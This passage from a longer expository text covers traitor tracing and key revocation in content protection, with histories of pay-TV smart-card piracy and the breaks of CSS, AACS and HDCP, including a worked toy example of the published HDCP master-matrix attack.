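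In the 16-device tree from the complete subtree method, device 12 holds its own key and the keys of groups 1–16, 9–16, 9–12 and 11–12. Before the provider has revoked any device, a pirate who has extracted these keys sells a decoder containing only the key for 1–16, which any of the 16 devices could have supplied. The provider disables the decoder by splitting the group into 1–8 and 9–16, and the pirate then sells a new one with the key for 9–16. After three more splits, the fifth decoder contains device 12's own key, which identifies it. The tracer could not have identified the device sooner, because each earlier decoder contained only a key that several devices shared.

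AACS uses the subset-difference method. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu found a similar attack on this method that yields up to 31 generations of decoders per traitor, so ten traitors could supply more than 300. If the authority took a month to find and disable each generation, the pirates could continue for 25 years.

A system in which every device has a single unshared key is immune to the attack, but impractical on this scale. The provider can instead start with smaller groups. If it divides the 2^31 devices into 256 groups, each traitor yields 23 generations. With 32,768 groups, the number falls to 16, but the header takes up half a megabyte before the provider revokes any devices. Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu (2010), in *Defending against the pirate evolution attack*, analysed this trade-off between resisting the attack and revoking devices efficiently, and reported that AACS had deployed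 their defence.

### Contributing keys in public

Traitors usually have to trust each other, or a pirate who collects their keys. Billet and Phan (2009), in *Traitors Collaborating in Public*, proposed an attack that needs no such trust. Each traitor publishes only keys that many other customers also have. In the tree of 16 devices, the owner of device 12 could publish the key for 9–16 and remain hidden among eight owners. If someone in the other half publishes the key for 1–8, the provider can shut out a decoder that has both keys only by using groups of four or fewer devices.

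Suppose the traitors publish the keys of all groups down to a level at which there are ρ groups. Each traitor then hides among N/ρ devices, and the provider has to send about ρ copies of the content key to shut out the decoder, even if the provider has revoked almost no devices. The attack succeeds if the header has no room for that many copies. It takes about ρ traitors if they check which keys are still missing before they publish, and about ρ ln ρ if they contribute at random.

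Billet and Phan concluded that a few thousand people could defeat AACS this way, each hidden among about a million others. They seem to have made an arithmetic error. They assumed a one-megabyte header and 21 bytes for each copy, which leaves room for about 50,000 copies, but they used 2^11.6, or about 3,100. With the correct number, the attack needs about 50,000 contributors if they coordinate, or 540,000 if they don't. Each would hide among about 43,000 positions in the tree, some of which may not belong to any device yet.

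The contributors must also be able to extract keys from their own devices. If someone publishes a program that does this for one popular player, many people could take part. But if all those players are in one branch of the tree, their keys cover only that branch, which the provider can revoke. The attack is therefore much harder than Billet and Phan suggest, although they were right that anonymity could lead to far larger coalitions than earlier work had assumed.

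Other cryptographers soon proposed defences. Zhao and Zhang (2011), in *Traitor Tracing against Public Collaboration*, described a scheme that resists the attack, and D'Arco and Pérez del Pozo (2011), in *Fighting Pirates 2.0*, presented measures against some versions of it. Phan and Trinh (2012), in *Resistance to Pirates 2.0*, borrowed a method from leakage-resilient cryptography, the study of systems that stay secure after part of a key leaks.

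### Tracing without revocation

Researchers at IBM argued that a tracing scheme is of little value in practice if it cannot also revoke keys, because the pirate decoder keeps working after the provider has found the traitor. They added that designers cannot always add revocation later. One public-key scheme traces coalitions of any size with messages that grow only with the square root of the number of users, but revoking a device would also shut out every device with a higher number. The researchers also argued that a scheme must be able to trace again after revoking the first traitors, since the pirates will return with other keys.

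Naor and Pinkas had given two reasons to trace that do not depend on revocation. The risk of discovery discourages customers from helping pirates, and the provider can take the traitors it finds to court. Both reasons apply only if the provider can identify its customers. A satellite operator has each subscriber's name and address, but a disc player's serial number may lead only to a shop that sold it for cash. The IBM argument is therefore convincing for disc players but too strong for subscriptions.

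A court may also ask whether the evidence is reliable. Naor and Pinkas mention an objection by the cryptographer Birgit Pfitzmann that a dishonest provider, who knows every key, could build a decoder from an innocent customer's keys and claim to have found it. She designed a scheme that prevents this, but it required far more computation. Naor and Pinkas replied that providers of many other services could also fabricate evidence, and that there was little sign that they did.

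### When to revoke

An authority that can trace and revoke keys may do better to wait before revoking one. Halderman and Felten showed this with a simple game. In it, an attacker has extracted one player's device key and keeps it secret, but publishes the content keys of a few discs every week. The authority has identified the player.

If the authority revokes the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device key secret. Once the attacker publishes it, anyone can decrypt every disc made before the revocation. If the authority does nothing, it loses only the discs whose content keys the attacker releases. It should therefore revoke only if the new films it would save are worth more than keeping the old ones protected.

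Suppose the keys to 1,000 old films are still secret, and that protection is worth $10,000 per old film and $500,000 per new one. Revocation puts $10 million at risk, the value of protecting 20 new films. The authority should therefore not revoke the player as long as it expects to lose fewer than 20 new films. An attacker who understands this can keep releasing keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

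The attacker can also wait until well after a film's release to publish its key. A later leak costs the studio less, so the authority has less reason to revoke. When content keys from a software player began to leak in early 2007, Halderman and Felten expected an uneasy equilibrium of this kind. They noted that before revoking, the authority could send honest users of the program an update with new keys and better protection. This makes revocation less disruptive but does not protect the old discs.

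Different versions of the content would not change the analysis much, because the game already assumes that the authority can identify the player. The assumption of a single attacker matters more, because if several groups hold keys from different players, any of them can open the old discs, and the authority gains less by holding back. The authority also has little to lose soon after a format's launch, when there are few old discs to protect.

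By contrast, the operator of a live television channel can usually revoke a leaked device key as soon as it finds one. Most viewers want tonight's match rather than last month's, so the operator loses little if a pirate publishes a key that no longer opens new broadcasts.

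## The record of pay television

A satellite operator sends the same signal to everyone in a region, whether or not they subscribe, and receivers usually cannot send anything back. Conditional access is the industry's name for the keys, cards and messages that allow only paying subscribers to watch. The first systems, in the 1970s, merely distorted the picture. By the late 1980s operators were using cryptography and smart cards, and pirates have attacked those systems ever since.

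### From the smart card to the picture

*Functional model of a conditional access system* (1995), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of broadcasters, describes the usual design. The operator scrambles the channel with keys called control words. It encrypts each control word under a service key and broadcasts it in an entitlement control message (ECM), together with the conditions for watching. The operator sends the service key in an entitlement management message (EMM), encrypted under a key stored on the subscriber's smart card.

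| Key | Who needs it | How it arrives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control word | The descrambler in every authorized box | In an ECM, the same for all subscribers | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Service key | Every authorized card | In an EMM addressed to a card or group of cards | For example, a month |
| Card key | One card | Already in the card | The life of the card |

The operator needs the middle level because the system can carry so few messages. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* puts the capacity of early systems at about ten per second. At that rate, sending a separate message to each of five million subscribers would take nearly six days, which is fast enough for next month's service key but too slow for a new control word.

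Consider a subscriber who is watching a football match on a channel that changes its control word every ten seconds:

1. Earlier in the month, the operator sent an EMM addressed to this subscriber's card. The card decrypted the service key and stored it, along with a list of the packages the subscriber had paid for.
2. At 20:00:00, the box is descrambling the picture with control word A.
3. At 20:00:05, an ECM arrives. It contains control word B, encrypted under the service key, and a condition: the viewer must have the sports package. The box passes the message to the card.
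4. The card finds the sports package on its list, decrypts B and returns it to the box, which keeps it ready.
5. At 20:00:10, the operator starts scrambling with B and changes a marker in the data packets. The box switches to B at that marker, and the picture continues without a break.

A neighbour who has not paid receives the same ECM, but the neighbour's card does not return B.

This design puts the expensive descrambling circuit in a box that lasts for years and the secrets in a cheap card. The EBU engineers listed replacing the card as one way to recover from piracy.

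### Cloned cards

VideoCrypt, which the British satellite broadcaster Sky used in the 1990s, did not follow this scheme closely. Its cards used a secret function to compute each control word from broadcast messages. *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, a set of slides by Kuhn, states that all VideoCrypt cards working on the same channel gave identical replies. The function and its key were therefore system-wide secrets. A pirate who extracted them from one card could make any number of clones and program them to ignore an order to switch off.

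The British pirate Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's cards, then sold forgeries through a front company in Ireland, where counterfeit cards were not yet illegal. By the middle of 1995, Sky was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards. Another operator lost its master keys without any attack on a card, when someone who had bought a second-hand computer looked at the hard disk out of curiosity and recovered a deleted copy of the entire subscriber management system.

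VideoCrypt decoders could also test whether a card was genuine. The card generated a random number, and the decoder sent one of two challenges based on it. A card needed a certain secret to answer both challenges for a new number. But the decoder had no memory to store earlier numbers and detect repeats, so a pirate card could keep reusing one recorded number and its two recorded answers. Kuhn adds that the first generation of decoders did not reject cards that failed the test.

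Operators were reluctant to issue new cards more than once a year because each round cost several dollars per subscriber, when most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month. But pirates offered clones of a new card within months, so operators looked for ways to disable the clones without replacing the genuine cards. One way was to broadcast messages that the card ran as programs. If a clone differed from the genuine card in any detail, even in its timing, the operator could write a program that produced the wrong control word on the clone.

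Anderson considers this one of the more effective tricks, while Kuhn reports that such surprises worked for only a few days. Both may be right, since a few days of blank screens on the weekend of a big fight can drive away many of a pirate's customers, but the trick doesn't make the extracted secret safe again. Anderson also notes that an operator should let a pirate build up a customer base before switching off the cards, because by then the pirate has driven out competitors and has more customers to disappoint.

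Better key management would have limited the damage. The Eurocrypt system arranged its cards in a binary tree, much like the trees used in revocation theory, and could exclude one card in ten million with fewer than fifty messages. Kuhn proposed a scheme called robust key management, which works much like the key pool that Garay and colleagues analysed. The pool has 300 keys in ten rows of 30, and each card holds one key from every row.

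Kuhn calculated that after pirates had opened 20 cards, an operator with five million subscribers would have to replace only about 4,200 genuine cards, or 0.08 percent. The share rises to 13 percent with 50 opened cards and to 71 percent, or about 3.5 million cards, with 100. A laboratory that has learned to open one card can usually open the next with much less work, so the operator would need to replace the keys in the table before the pirates had opened many cards.

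Kuhn concluded that smart cards of the time were unsuitable for holding global secrets, and that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected to make a million dollars from it. Manufacturers later made reverse-engineering harder by building secret encryption algorithms into the card's circuits. According to Anderson, only a handful of laboratories could then attack the cards, and the industry hired or sponsored many of them.

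### Nine million cards and a $1,500 award

Most public figures on the cost of cloning come from lawsuits against NDS, which made conditional-access systems and was controlled by Rupert Murdoch's company. Canal Plus, a French rival, accused NDS of breaking the software in its cards and publishing the code on the internet, where counterfeiters found it. Next TV's *Canal Plus* reported that the French company estimated its damages at more than $1 billion and that NDS called the charges baseless. The British broadcaster ITV Digital claimed to have lost £100 million, according to Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*.

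No court decided whether any of this was true. CNN Money's *Satellite Espionage?* (2003) explained that the owner of Canal Plus agreed to withdraw the suit as part of a deal to sell its Italian television business to Murdoch. TV Tech's *Canal+ litigation against NDS terminated* reported that the suit was dismissed with prejudice, so Canal Plus cannot bring the same claims again.

EchoStar, the American satellite operator that became Dish Network, took a similar case to trial. It had replaced more than 9 million cards and was reportedly seeking as much as $1 billion, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008). The jury rejected EchoStar's main claim, about an internet posting of December 2000, according to the legal blog post *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes*. The jury found NDS liable only for much narrower violations. The *Amended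 Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2012) awarded EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages and about $420 in other payments, and ordered it to pay NDS $17.9 million in legal fees.

The jury assessed the actual damage at $45.69, the price of one smart card, on each of two counts, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. At that price, 9 million cards would cost about $410 million. At the "several dollars" per card that Anderson gives for an earlier period, they would cost a tenth of that or less. The verdict means only that EchoStar failed to persuade the jury that NDS was responsible for most of the piracy, not that the piracy was harmless.

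Replacing cards also takes a long time. In early 2009, the chief executive of DISH Network told analysts that another round of replacement was more than half complete and would finish around the middle of the year, after which the company would start testing the switch-off. An operator cannot retire the old keys while honest subscribers still depend on them, so pirates who have those keys can use them until the switch-off.

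Some operators also pursued viewers. According to Stanford CIS (2007), DirecTV pursued hundreds of thousands of people for buying smart-card equipment and made little effort to separate lawful uses from piracy. Stanford's law school had helped oppose the company in court.

### One paid card for many boxes

To clone a card, a pirate has to extract its secrets. Control-word sharing leaves the card's keys secret and requires only a working card and a subscription. The card returns each control word to the box through exposed metal contacts, and in the original designs it did so unencrypted. A subscriber can place a computer between the card and the box, copy every control word and send it to other people, whose boxes use it to unscramble the same satellite signal.

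The designers of the European digital standard, Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB), knew that someone could read control words there. *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), a paper by the consultancy Farncombe, explains that they expected the operator to have changed the control word by the time a hacker could put it into an unauthorized box. They therefore left its protection to each manufacturer.

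With VideoCrypt, hobbyists had already found a way around the time limit. One subscriber recorded the control words for a programme, such as that evening's *Star Trek*, and posted them on a web page. Other people taped the scrambled broadcast, then downloaded the control words to unscramble it. Anderson writes that this remained a minor nuisance because few viewers would buy or build the necessary adapter.

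Fast internet connections let pirates share control words live. A DVB control word is 8 bytes long, so if a channel changes it every ten seconds, sending it to a pirate box takes less than one byte per second. A server could supply 100,000 boxes with about 640 kilobits per second, excluding connection overhead. Sending the decrypted picture to the same viewers at 5 megabits per second each would take 500 gigabits per second.

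Changing the control word more often does not stop pirates from sharing it, because their customers need each one only by the time their own boxes must use it. The operator has to send the ECM early enough for subscribers' cards to process it, and the pirate's server can send the resulting control word over the internet in a fraction of a second. If the operator changed the control word every second instead of every ten, the server would send ten times as much data, which is still very little. A pirate box can also store the scrambled signal for a few seconds before descrambling it, so a control word that arrives late still works. A short life makes a stolen control word useless for later programmes, but the pirate has a card that produces new ones.

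Farncombe found a website that offered such a service from £20 a month. It warned that because all DVB boxes contain the same descrambler, control words from one hacked box could work in other operators' boxes if those boxes could receive the signal. Farncombe believed the practice was about to grow rapidly, though it also sold security audits to the operators it was warning.

### Locking the control word to one chip

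The usual fix is for the card to encrypt the control word again before sending it out, using a pairing key that it shares with the chip in the subscriber's receiver. Each receiver has a different pairing key. The chip decrypts the control word and sends it directly to the descrambler, so someone who taps the card's contacts gets a message that only that receiver can use.

Inside the chip, a key ladder performs two decryptions in a fixed order. It uses a secret unique to the chip to decrypt the pairing key, then uses the pairing key to decrypt the control word. Software can start the sequence but must not be able to read or redirect the keys that pass through it.

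In 2012, the Polish research company Security Explorations announced that it had broken this arrangement in receivers used by a Polish satellite platform. Its later report, *The Origin and Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in ST Chipsets*, says that software could extract control words from two STMicroelectronics chip models, and the pairing key from one of them. A second, smaller processor on that chip had access to keys that the main processor could not reach. According to Security Explorations' account of a meeting with STMicroelectronics, the manufacturer's engineers had concentrated on physical attacks and had not considered one made entirely through software.

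The work took Security Explorations about a year and a half. The researchers also showed that malicious software, installed over the internet, could steal and redistribute the signal from an ordinary subscriber's receiver without the subscriber knowing. An operator that traced the leak would have found an innocent customer. The platform's web service had closed that route into the receivers by January 2012, but the weaknesses in the chips were harder to remove. In 2018, Security Explorations found another flaw in a version of the chip that had resisted the earlier attacks.

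Although every receiver had its own pairing key, stealing one key could be enough to decrypt a channel for everyone. A stolen pairing key decrypts only the messages meant for one receiver, but those messages contain the channel's control words, which are the same for every customer.

Vendors drew conclusions that favoured their own products. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) argued that pirates can choose among all the receivers an operator has in use, so the weakest model determines the risk. This is persuasive regardless of the merits of Rambus' hardware, because a pirate needs only one source of control words. NAGRA's *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016) claimed that the only remedy for a broken chip is usually to replace the receiver, and that a key ladder built to a public standard is an attractive target because one break affects every operator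 that uses it. NAGRA recommended its own secret design instead. A secret design may delay an attack, but if many operators use it, one break still affects them all.

### A chip that makes its own key

Most pairing systems also had a weakness outside the receiver, because the manufacturer or another trusted party kept a secret that matched what it had installed in the chips. If that secret leaked, the operator could restore security only by replacing every receiver. *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems*, by Roelse, a researcher at the conditional-access company Irdeto, proposes a protocol that avoids this weakness.

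Each chip has a private key that never leaves it, and the trusted party keeps only the matching public key. The operator has a pair of signing keys, and its public one is P. The protocol then works as follows:

1. For each chip, the operator chooses a long-term key L, encrypts it under the chip's public key and signs the result. The chip checks the signature with P and decrypts L.
2. For each new control word, the operator chooses a random number r and computes the control word as h(r, P), where h is a hash function, which turns its input into a short value that nobody can feasibly trace back or match with a different input.
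3. The operator broadcasts r in an ECM. The software or card in an authorized receiver encrypts r under L and passes it to the chip.
4. The chip decrypts r and computes h(r, P) for itself.

Suppose a pirate has obtained a control word and r from another receiver and wants to use them in an uncompromised chip that has no subscription. The pirate could choose a new L for that chip and sign it with a new signing key, but the chip would then include the pirate's public key in the hash and compute the wrong control word. If the pirate supplies the operator's P instead, the chip accepts only an L that the operator has signed, and the pirate cannot encrypt r under that L without knowing it.

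If thieves copy all the secrets held by the operator and the trusted party, these two can generate new keys and keep using the same chips, because the thieves still do not have the private keys inside the chips. Roelse states that with all existing protocols that offer the same protections, every subscriber would need a new receiver after such a theft. The European standards body ETSI included the protocol in a standard in 2017.

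Someone who breaks into a subscribed chip can still publish its control words under the protocol. The protocol stops other people from using them in compliant chips, but not in a pirate receiver with its own descrambler. Roelse relied partly on the licensing and secrecy of the DVB scrambling algorithm to keep such receivers rare, although the original version had leaked in 2002. Roelse suggested using traitor tracing to find the chip that leaked the control words, and then revoking it.

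### A system without a card to tap

DigiCipher 2, a system in millions of North American receivers, avoided the exposed link by handling the keys and descrambling the channel in a single chip. In *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, the security researcher Gerlinsky (2016) found that the system uses four levels of keys. Each receiver has its own seed keys, which last for the life of the receiver. The seed keys decrypt a category key, which lasts about a month. The category key decrypts a programme key, which lasts a day or one pay-per-view event. The chip then computes a working key from the programme key and a counter in the broadcast, and replaces it as often as every 133 milliseconds.

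Gerlinsky physically extracted the program from the chip, worked out how it handled keys, and wrote software that could replace the receiver. The software still needed keys from a receiver with a subscription. However, some channels used fixed keys stored in the chip's permanent memory.

Gerlinsky judges that both the single chip and the rapid key changes make key sharing difficult. The single chip seems much more important, because anyone who extracts a day's programme key can compute every working key for that channel, however quickly they change. The category key is even more useful to a pirate, since all authorized receivers share it and it lasts about a month. A pirate who could extract it from one subscribed receiver each month could supply many others with the channels that key covers.

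The chip also could not accept new software. Gerlinsky considers this both a strength, because an attacker cannot install a permanent back door, and a weakness, because the operator cannot send out a countermeasure the way Sky did with its cards.

### What operators disclose

In February 2019, Security Explorations asked more than 20 television operators, receiver makers and conditional-access companies whether the flaws in the STMicroelectronics chips had affected them. Most did not reply. DirecTV said it did not use the chips, and Irdeto said confidentiality agreements prevented it from commenting. A company may ignore such a question for many reasons, so Security Explorations went too far in assuming that those that did not reply were probably affected. STMicroelectronics had refused to give any details since 2012. According to its own figures, it had shipped 541 million decoder chips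 by 2008, but these included many models, and nobody outside the company knows how many were vulnerable.

Public estimates of losses are no better. Sky's estimate of 5 percent is about three decades old, and no court tested the figures claimed by Canal Plus and ITV Digital. *Business Opportunities and Risks from Pay-TV Piracy* (Loebbecke and Fischer, 2005) covers the European piracy market, but only up to its publication. Pirates have also moved to streaming the decrypted picture over the internet, according to a vendor quoted in Satellite Today's *Broadcast Cybersecurity Moves Beyond the Smart-Card-Hack Age*. A current total for piracy would therefore not measure how much of it still depends on stolen keys.

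The known cases show how keys leaked and how operators responded, but not how often such systems fail. Researchers and courts document systems that broke. Operators have little to report if their keys have never leaked, and good reason to keep quiet if their keys have leaked without outsiders noticing.

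## The record of DVD, Blu-ray and the HDMI link

Unlike a broadcaster, a film studio sells discs that people keep for decades, and nobody can change the keys on a disc after it is pressed. The film and electronics industries built three systems for this market, and outsiders broke all of them. The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts DVDs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts Blu-ray discs, and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a screen.

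### DVD: one key for all of a maker's players

The studios refused to release films on DVD without copy protection, so Toshiba and Matsushita developed CSS in 1996. According to Hoy (1999), in *Declaration of John J. Hoy*, the designers set aside about 400 master keys and assigned each licensed manufacturer its own set. Hoy was president of the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the system and was suing people who had posted a decryption program. The computer scientist Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, gave evidence for the other side and described the whole hierarchy:

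```
player key     stored in the player; the same in every unit of a product
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
disc key       one per disc, which carries 409 encrypted copies of it
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
title key      one per film file
      |
      |  decrypts
      v
film
```

Every key was 40 bits long, so the 409 copies took up about two kilobytes. The header could be this short because it served a few hundred products instead of millions of separate players. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave its copy of the disc key off new discs. But then those discs would not play for any customer who had bought that product, and a standalone DVD player had no way to receive a new key.

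CSS therefore depended on every manufacturer keeping its keys secret. Hoy reports that under the licence a company could at first show the secrets to only three employees, that each violation could cost it $1 million, and that makers of player software had to disguise the keys in their programs.

According to the appeals-court opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Newman, 2001), Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met on the internet reverse-engineered a licensed player program for Windows in September 1999 and extracted its keys. Johansen was apparently trying to develop a player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one, according to the same opinion. The keys belonged to a company called Xing, which had neglected to encrypt its key inside the program, according to *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* (Patrizio, 1999). By 25 October, Johansen had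 posted DeCSS, a program that copied a DVD to a computer's hard disk without the encryption.

The Xing key helped the attackers find other player keys. Anyone who had it could recover the disc key of any DVD, and each DVD also carried its disc key encrypted under 408 other player keys. The attackers therefore knew what each of these encrypted copies should decrypt to, and could try possible player keys until one produced that result. Johansen told Patrizio that the group had found more than 170 keys this way before losing interest.

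Two weeks after DeCSS appeared, Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, showed how to find a disc key without a player key. Every disc contains a check value that lets a player confirm it has decrypted the disc key correctly, and an attacker can use the same value to test guesses. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Flaws in the cipher reduced the work to about 33 million steps, and an ordinary computer of the time found a disc key in less than 18 seconds. Stevenson attributed the short keys to American export rules, which then restricted strong encryption, but noted that the cipher was much weaker than even those rules required.

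The studios revoked the Xing key, and Touretzky testified that players relying on it could no longer play new films. By then, however, attackers had recovered all the other player keys, and newer copying programs found the title key directly in under a minute. The revocation therefore made no difference to anyone using those programs.

Stevenson argued that the CSS cipher was so weak that attackers could have broken it even if the hardware had been perfectly secure. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, argued that a strong cipher would also have failed, because software players have to hold the keys on a computer the attacker controls. Either weakness was enough to open the discs then on sale, but the weak cipher did more lasting harm. With long keys and a sound cipher, attackers could have used the Xing key to open every existing DVD, but not to find the other 408 player keys. The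 studios could then have protected new discs by leaving Xing's key off them, at least until another manufacturer made a similar mistake.

The industry also tried to suppress the program. Hoy reported that the studios' trade association had sent notices to 66 websites and internet providers, and that about 25 had complied. In 2000, an American court banned one publisher from posting DeCSS, and the appeals court upheld the ban the following year. In September 2001, Touretzky checked 18 websites from a Google search for a similar program and confirmed that nine offered copies. *The Wall Street Journal* had printed the Xing key as a haiku.

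The music companies refused to use CSS for DVD-Audio. Hoy wrote that their refusal delayed the format by at least six months while engineers developed another system.

### AACS: a key that opened a generation of discs

The companies behind AACS included film studios, electronics manufacturers, Intel, Microsoft and IBM. They published its specification in 2005 and used it for the rival high-definition formats Blu-ray and the short-lived HD DVD. AACS replaced the secret 40-bit cipher with the Advanced Encryption Standard, using 128-bit keys. It also allowed each player to have its own device keys, which the licensing authority could revoke individually by the subset-difference method.

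The header that makes this possible is called the media key block. A player opens a disc in four steps:

1. It uses its device keys to compute a processing key, which is the key of one group of players in the subset-difference tree.
2. With the processing key, it decrypts one of the copies of the media key in the media key block.
3. It combines the media key with the volume identifier, a number that a factory can write on a disc but an ordinary disc burner cannot.
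4. It uses the result to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film.

Because of the volume identifier, people can't make a working copy by burning all the encrypted data onto a blank disc. The disc drive provides the identifier only after the player program sends it a signed certificate.

In December 2006, eight months after the first discs went on sale, a programmer using the name muslix64 released a program that performed only the last part of this process. Each film had its own title key, which users had to supply themselves. Freedom to Tinker reported the following month that the popular player program WinDVD left the title key in the computer's memory when it finished playing a disc. Websites soon claimed to have title keys for about fifty HD DVDs, a third of those that Amazon sold. Schneier (2007), in *Blu-ray Cracked*, noted that the designers had meant AACS to recover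 from attacks like this, and that this one would test whether it could.

On 13 February 2007, someone published a much more useful key, a processing key. It worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc the studios had released, even though each film had its own title key.

If the authority has not revoked any players in the 16-device tree from the revocation schemes, it can treat all 16 as one group, whose key every player can compute. Each disc then carries its media key encrypted under that group key, which is the same for every disc. Someone who publishes the group key therefore gives everybody the first secret needed to open all the discs. Dividing the players into several groups would not help, because each disc would carry a separately encrypted copy of the media key for each group, and a copying program needs to decrypt only one of them.

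The volume identifier was a smaller obstacle. In March 2007, someone published the private key that the program PowerDVD used to identify itself to disc drives. In April, hobbyists modified the software inside some drives so the drives would return the identifier without requiring a certificate.

On 16 April, the authority announced that it had revoked the keys of WinDVD and PowerDVD. In the blacklisting game, an authority may refrain from revoking keys to protect its old discs, but the published processing key could already decrypt them. Users of the two programs had to install updates with new keys before they could play new films.

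New discs used groups that left out the revoked players, so the old processing key did not decrypt those discs. The attackers then needed keys from a player that the authority had not revoked.

They found them quickly. The first discs with the new media key block, a set of the *Matrix* films, had an official release date of 22 May 2007, and someone had already circumvented the new block on 17 May. The processing key itself appeared in the comments on a blog on 23 May. The public record for some of the early generations is as follows:

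| Version of the media key block | First discs | First public circumvention | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

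The longer intervals at the end may mean that player makers had learned to hide their keys better, or that people waited longer to publish their results. The dates record when someone made a result public, which can be long after the first success. SlySoft, which sold a program that copied Blu-ray discs, had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. It claimed that the program did not depend on leaked keys and that revocation would not affect it, but did not explain how the program worked.

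Revocation did not protect discs that people already owned. A copy of *The Last Samurai* from April 2006 still carries the first media key block, and the number published in February 2007 still opens that block. The authority could only try to make the number hard to find. *The HD-DVD key fiasco* (Tyre, 2007) relays a commentary by an EFF lawyer who called this effort futile. When the news site Digg removed posts containing the number, its users kept posting it until the site gave up.

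AACS nevertheless did better than CSS. Attackers did not need to break its cipher or find a flaw in the subset-difference method, because they took the keys from the memory of computers running licensed player programs. Revocation stopped the old keys from opening new discs, although attackers had found a way into two of the five later versions in the table by the day of release. The authority could also trace pirates by putting different versions of scenes on a disc, though in January 2007 Freedom to Tinker reported not yet having seen a disc that did this.

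### HDCP: adding up to a shared key

A player has to send the decrypted film to a screen, and anyone could record it from an unprotected cable. Intel developed HDCP to encrypt the signal on that cable. Any player must work with any screen, including models that do not yet exist, so the two devices have to agree on a key when somebody connects them.

Each device has a public vector, which is a list of 40 digits containing 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a secret vector of 40 numbers. When devices A and B connect, they exchange their public vectors. A adds up its own secret numbers at the positions where B's public vector has a one. B does the same with its secret numbers and A's public vector. Each keeps only the last 56 bits of its sum, and the two devices get the same key.

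The sums agree because the licensing authority computes every secret vector from one master matrix, S, a table of 40 rows and 40 columns in which the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. If v is a device's public vector and u its secret vector, then

u = Sv.

That is, the authority adds the columns of S at the positions where v has a one. A's sum is u_A · v_B and B's sum is u_B · v_A. Both equal v_A · S v_B because S is symmetric.

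A toy version with three positions instead of 40 makes the weakness easier to see. It keeps only the last two digits of every sum and ignores the rule that half the digits must be ones. Suppose the authority has chosen this master matrix:

```
          12   57   30
    S  =  57   41   85
          30   85   63
```

It issues keys to three devices:

| Device | Public vector | Secret vector |
|---|---|---|
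| A | 1, 1, 0 | 69, 98, 15 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 87, 26, 48 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 99, 83, 78 |

For example, A's secret vector is the sum of the first two columns. When A and B meet, A adds its second and third secret numbers, 98 and 15, to get 113, then drops the first digit to get 13. B does the same with its first and second, 87 and 26, and also gets 13.

Now suppose an attacker has extracted all three secret vectors but has never seen S. The attacker can recover it by subtraction:

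1. C's public vector minus B's is 1, 0, 0. So C's secret vector minus B's must be the first column: 12, 57, 30.
2. C's public vector minus A's is 0, 0, 1. So C's secret vector minus A's is the third column: 30, 85, 63. (The middle number is 83 − 98 = −15, which becomes 85 when only the last two digits count.)
3. A's secret vector is the sum of the first two columns. Subtracting the first column from it leaves the second: 57, 41, 85.

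The attacker now has the whole matrix and can issue keys just as the authority does. For a new device D with the public vector 1, 0, 1, the attacker adds the first and third columns and gets the secret vector 42, 42, 93. When D connects to A, D adds 42 and 42, A adds 69 and 15, and both get 84. A cannot detect that the authority never issued D's keys.

The attack needs three devices here because the matrix has three columns, and about 40 in the real system. The devices' public vectors must be independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If C's public vector were the sum of A's and B's, its secret vector would also be the sum of theirs, and the attacker would learn nothing new by opening C.

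Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues published this attack in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. They calculated that 40 randomly chosen devices are enough about 30 percent of the time, 44 devices 94 percent of the time, and 50 devices 99.9 percent of the time. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker can check whether a set of devices is suitable before opening any of them. Solving the equations takes a few seconds on a desktop computer.

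Crosby and colleagues did not know how the authority generated the keys, but they proved that any method that makes all the sums agree has the same flaw. Suppose device C's public vector is a combination of A's and B's, and C connects to a partner, P. P adds up its own secret numbers, so its total for C must be the same combination of its totals for A and B. C must compute the same total as P, for every possible P. C's secret vector must therefore act as the same combination of A's and B's secret vectors, which is all the attacker needs.

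The scheme closely resembled one that the cryptographer Rolf Blom had published in the 1980s. Blom knew that users might pool their keys to break his scheme, and he tried to make the number of users required as large as possible for a given amount of storage. A threshold of 40 might be reasonable for a closed group whose members know each other, but it is far too low for a consumer product, since anyone can buy 40 screens. Crosby and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could even buy the keys from the authority, which sold manufacturers 10,000 sets for $16,000, or $1.60 each.

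HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the circuit had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic switches of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard public-key encryption would have brought the total to just under 30,000. The smaller circuit made devices slightly cheaper, but it relied on a scheme in which the keys from 40 devices could reveal the secret protecting the whole system.

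### The master matrix becomes public

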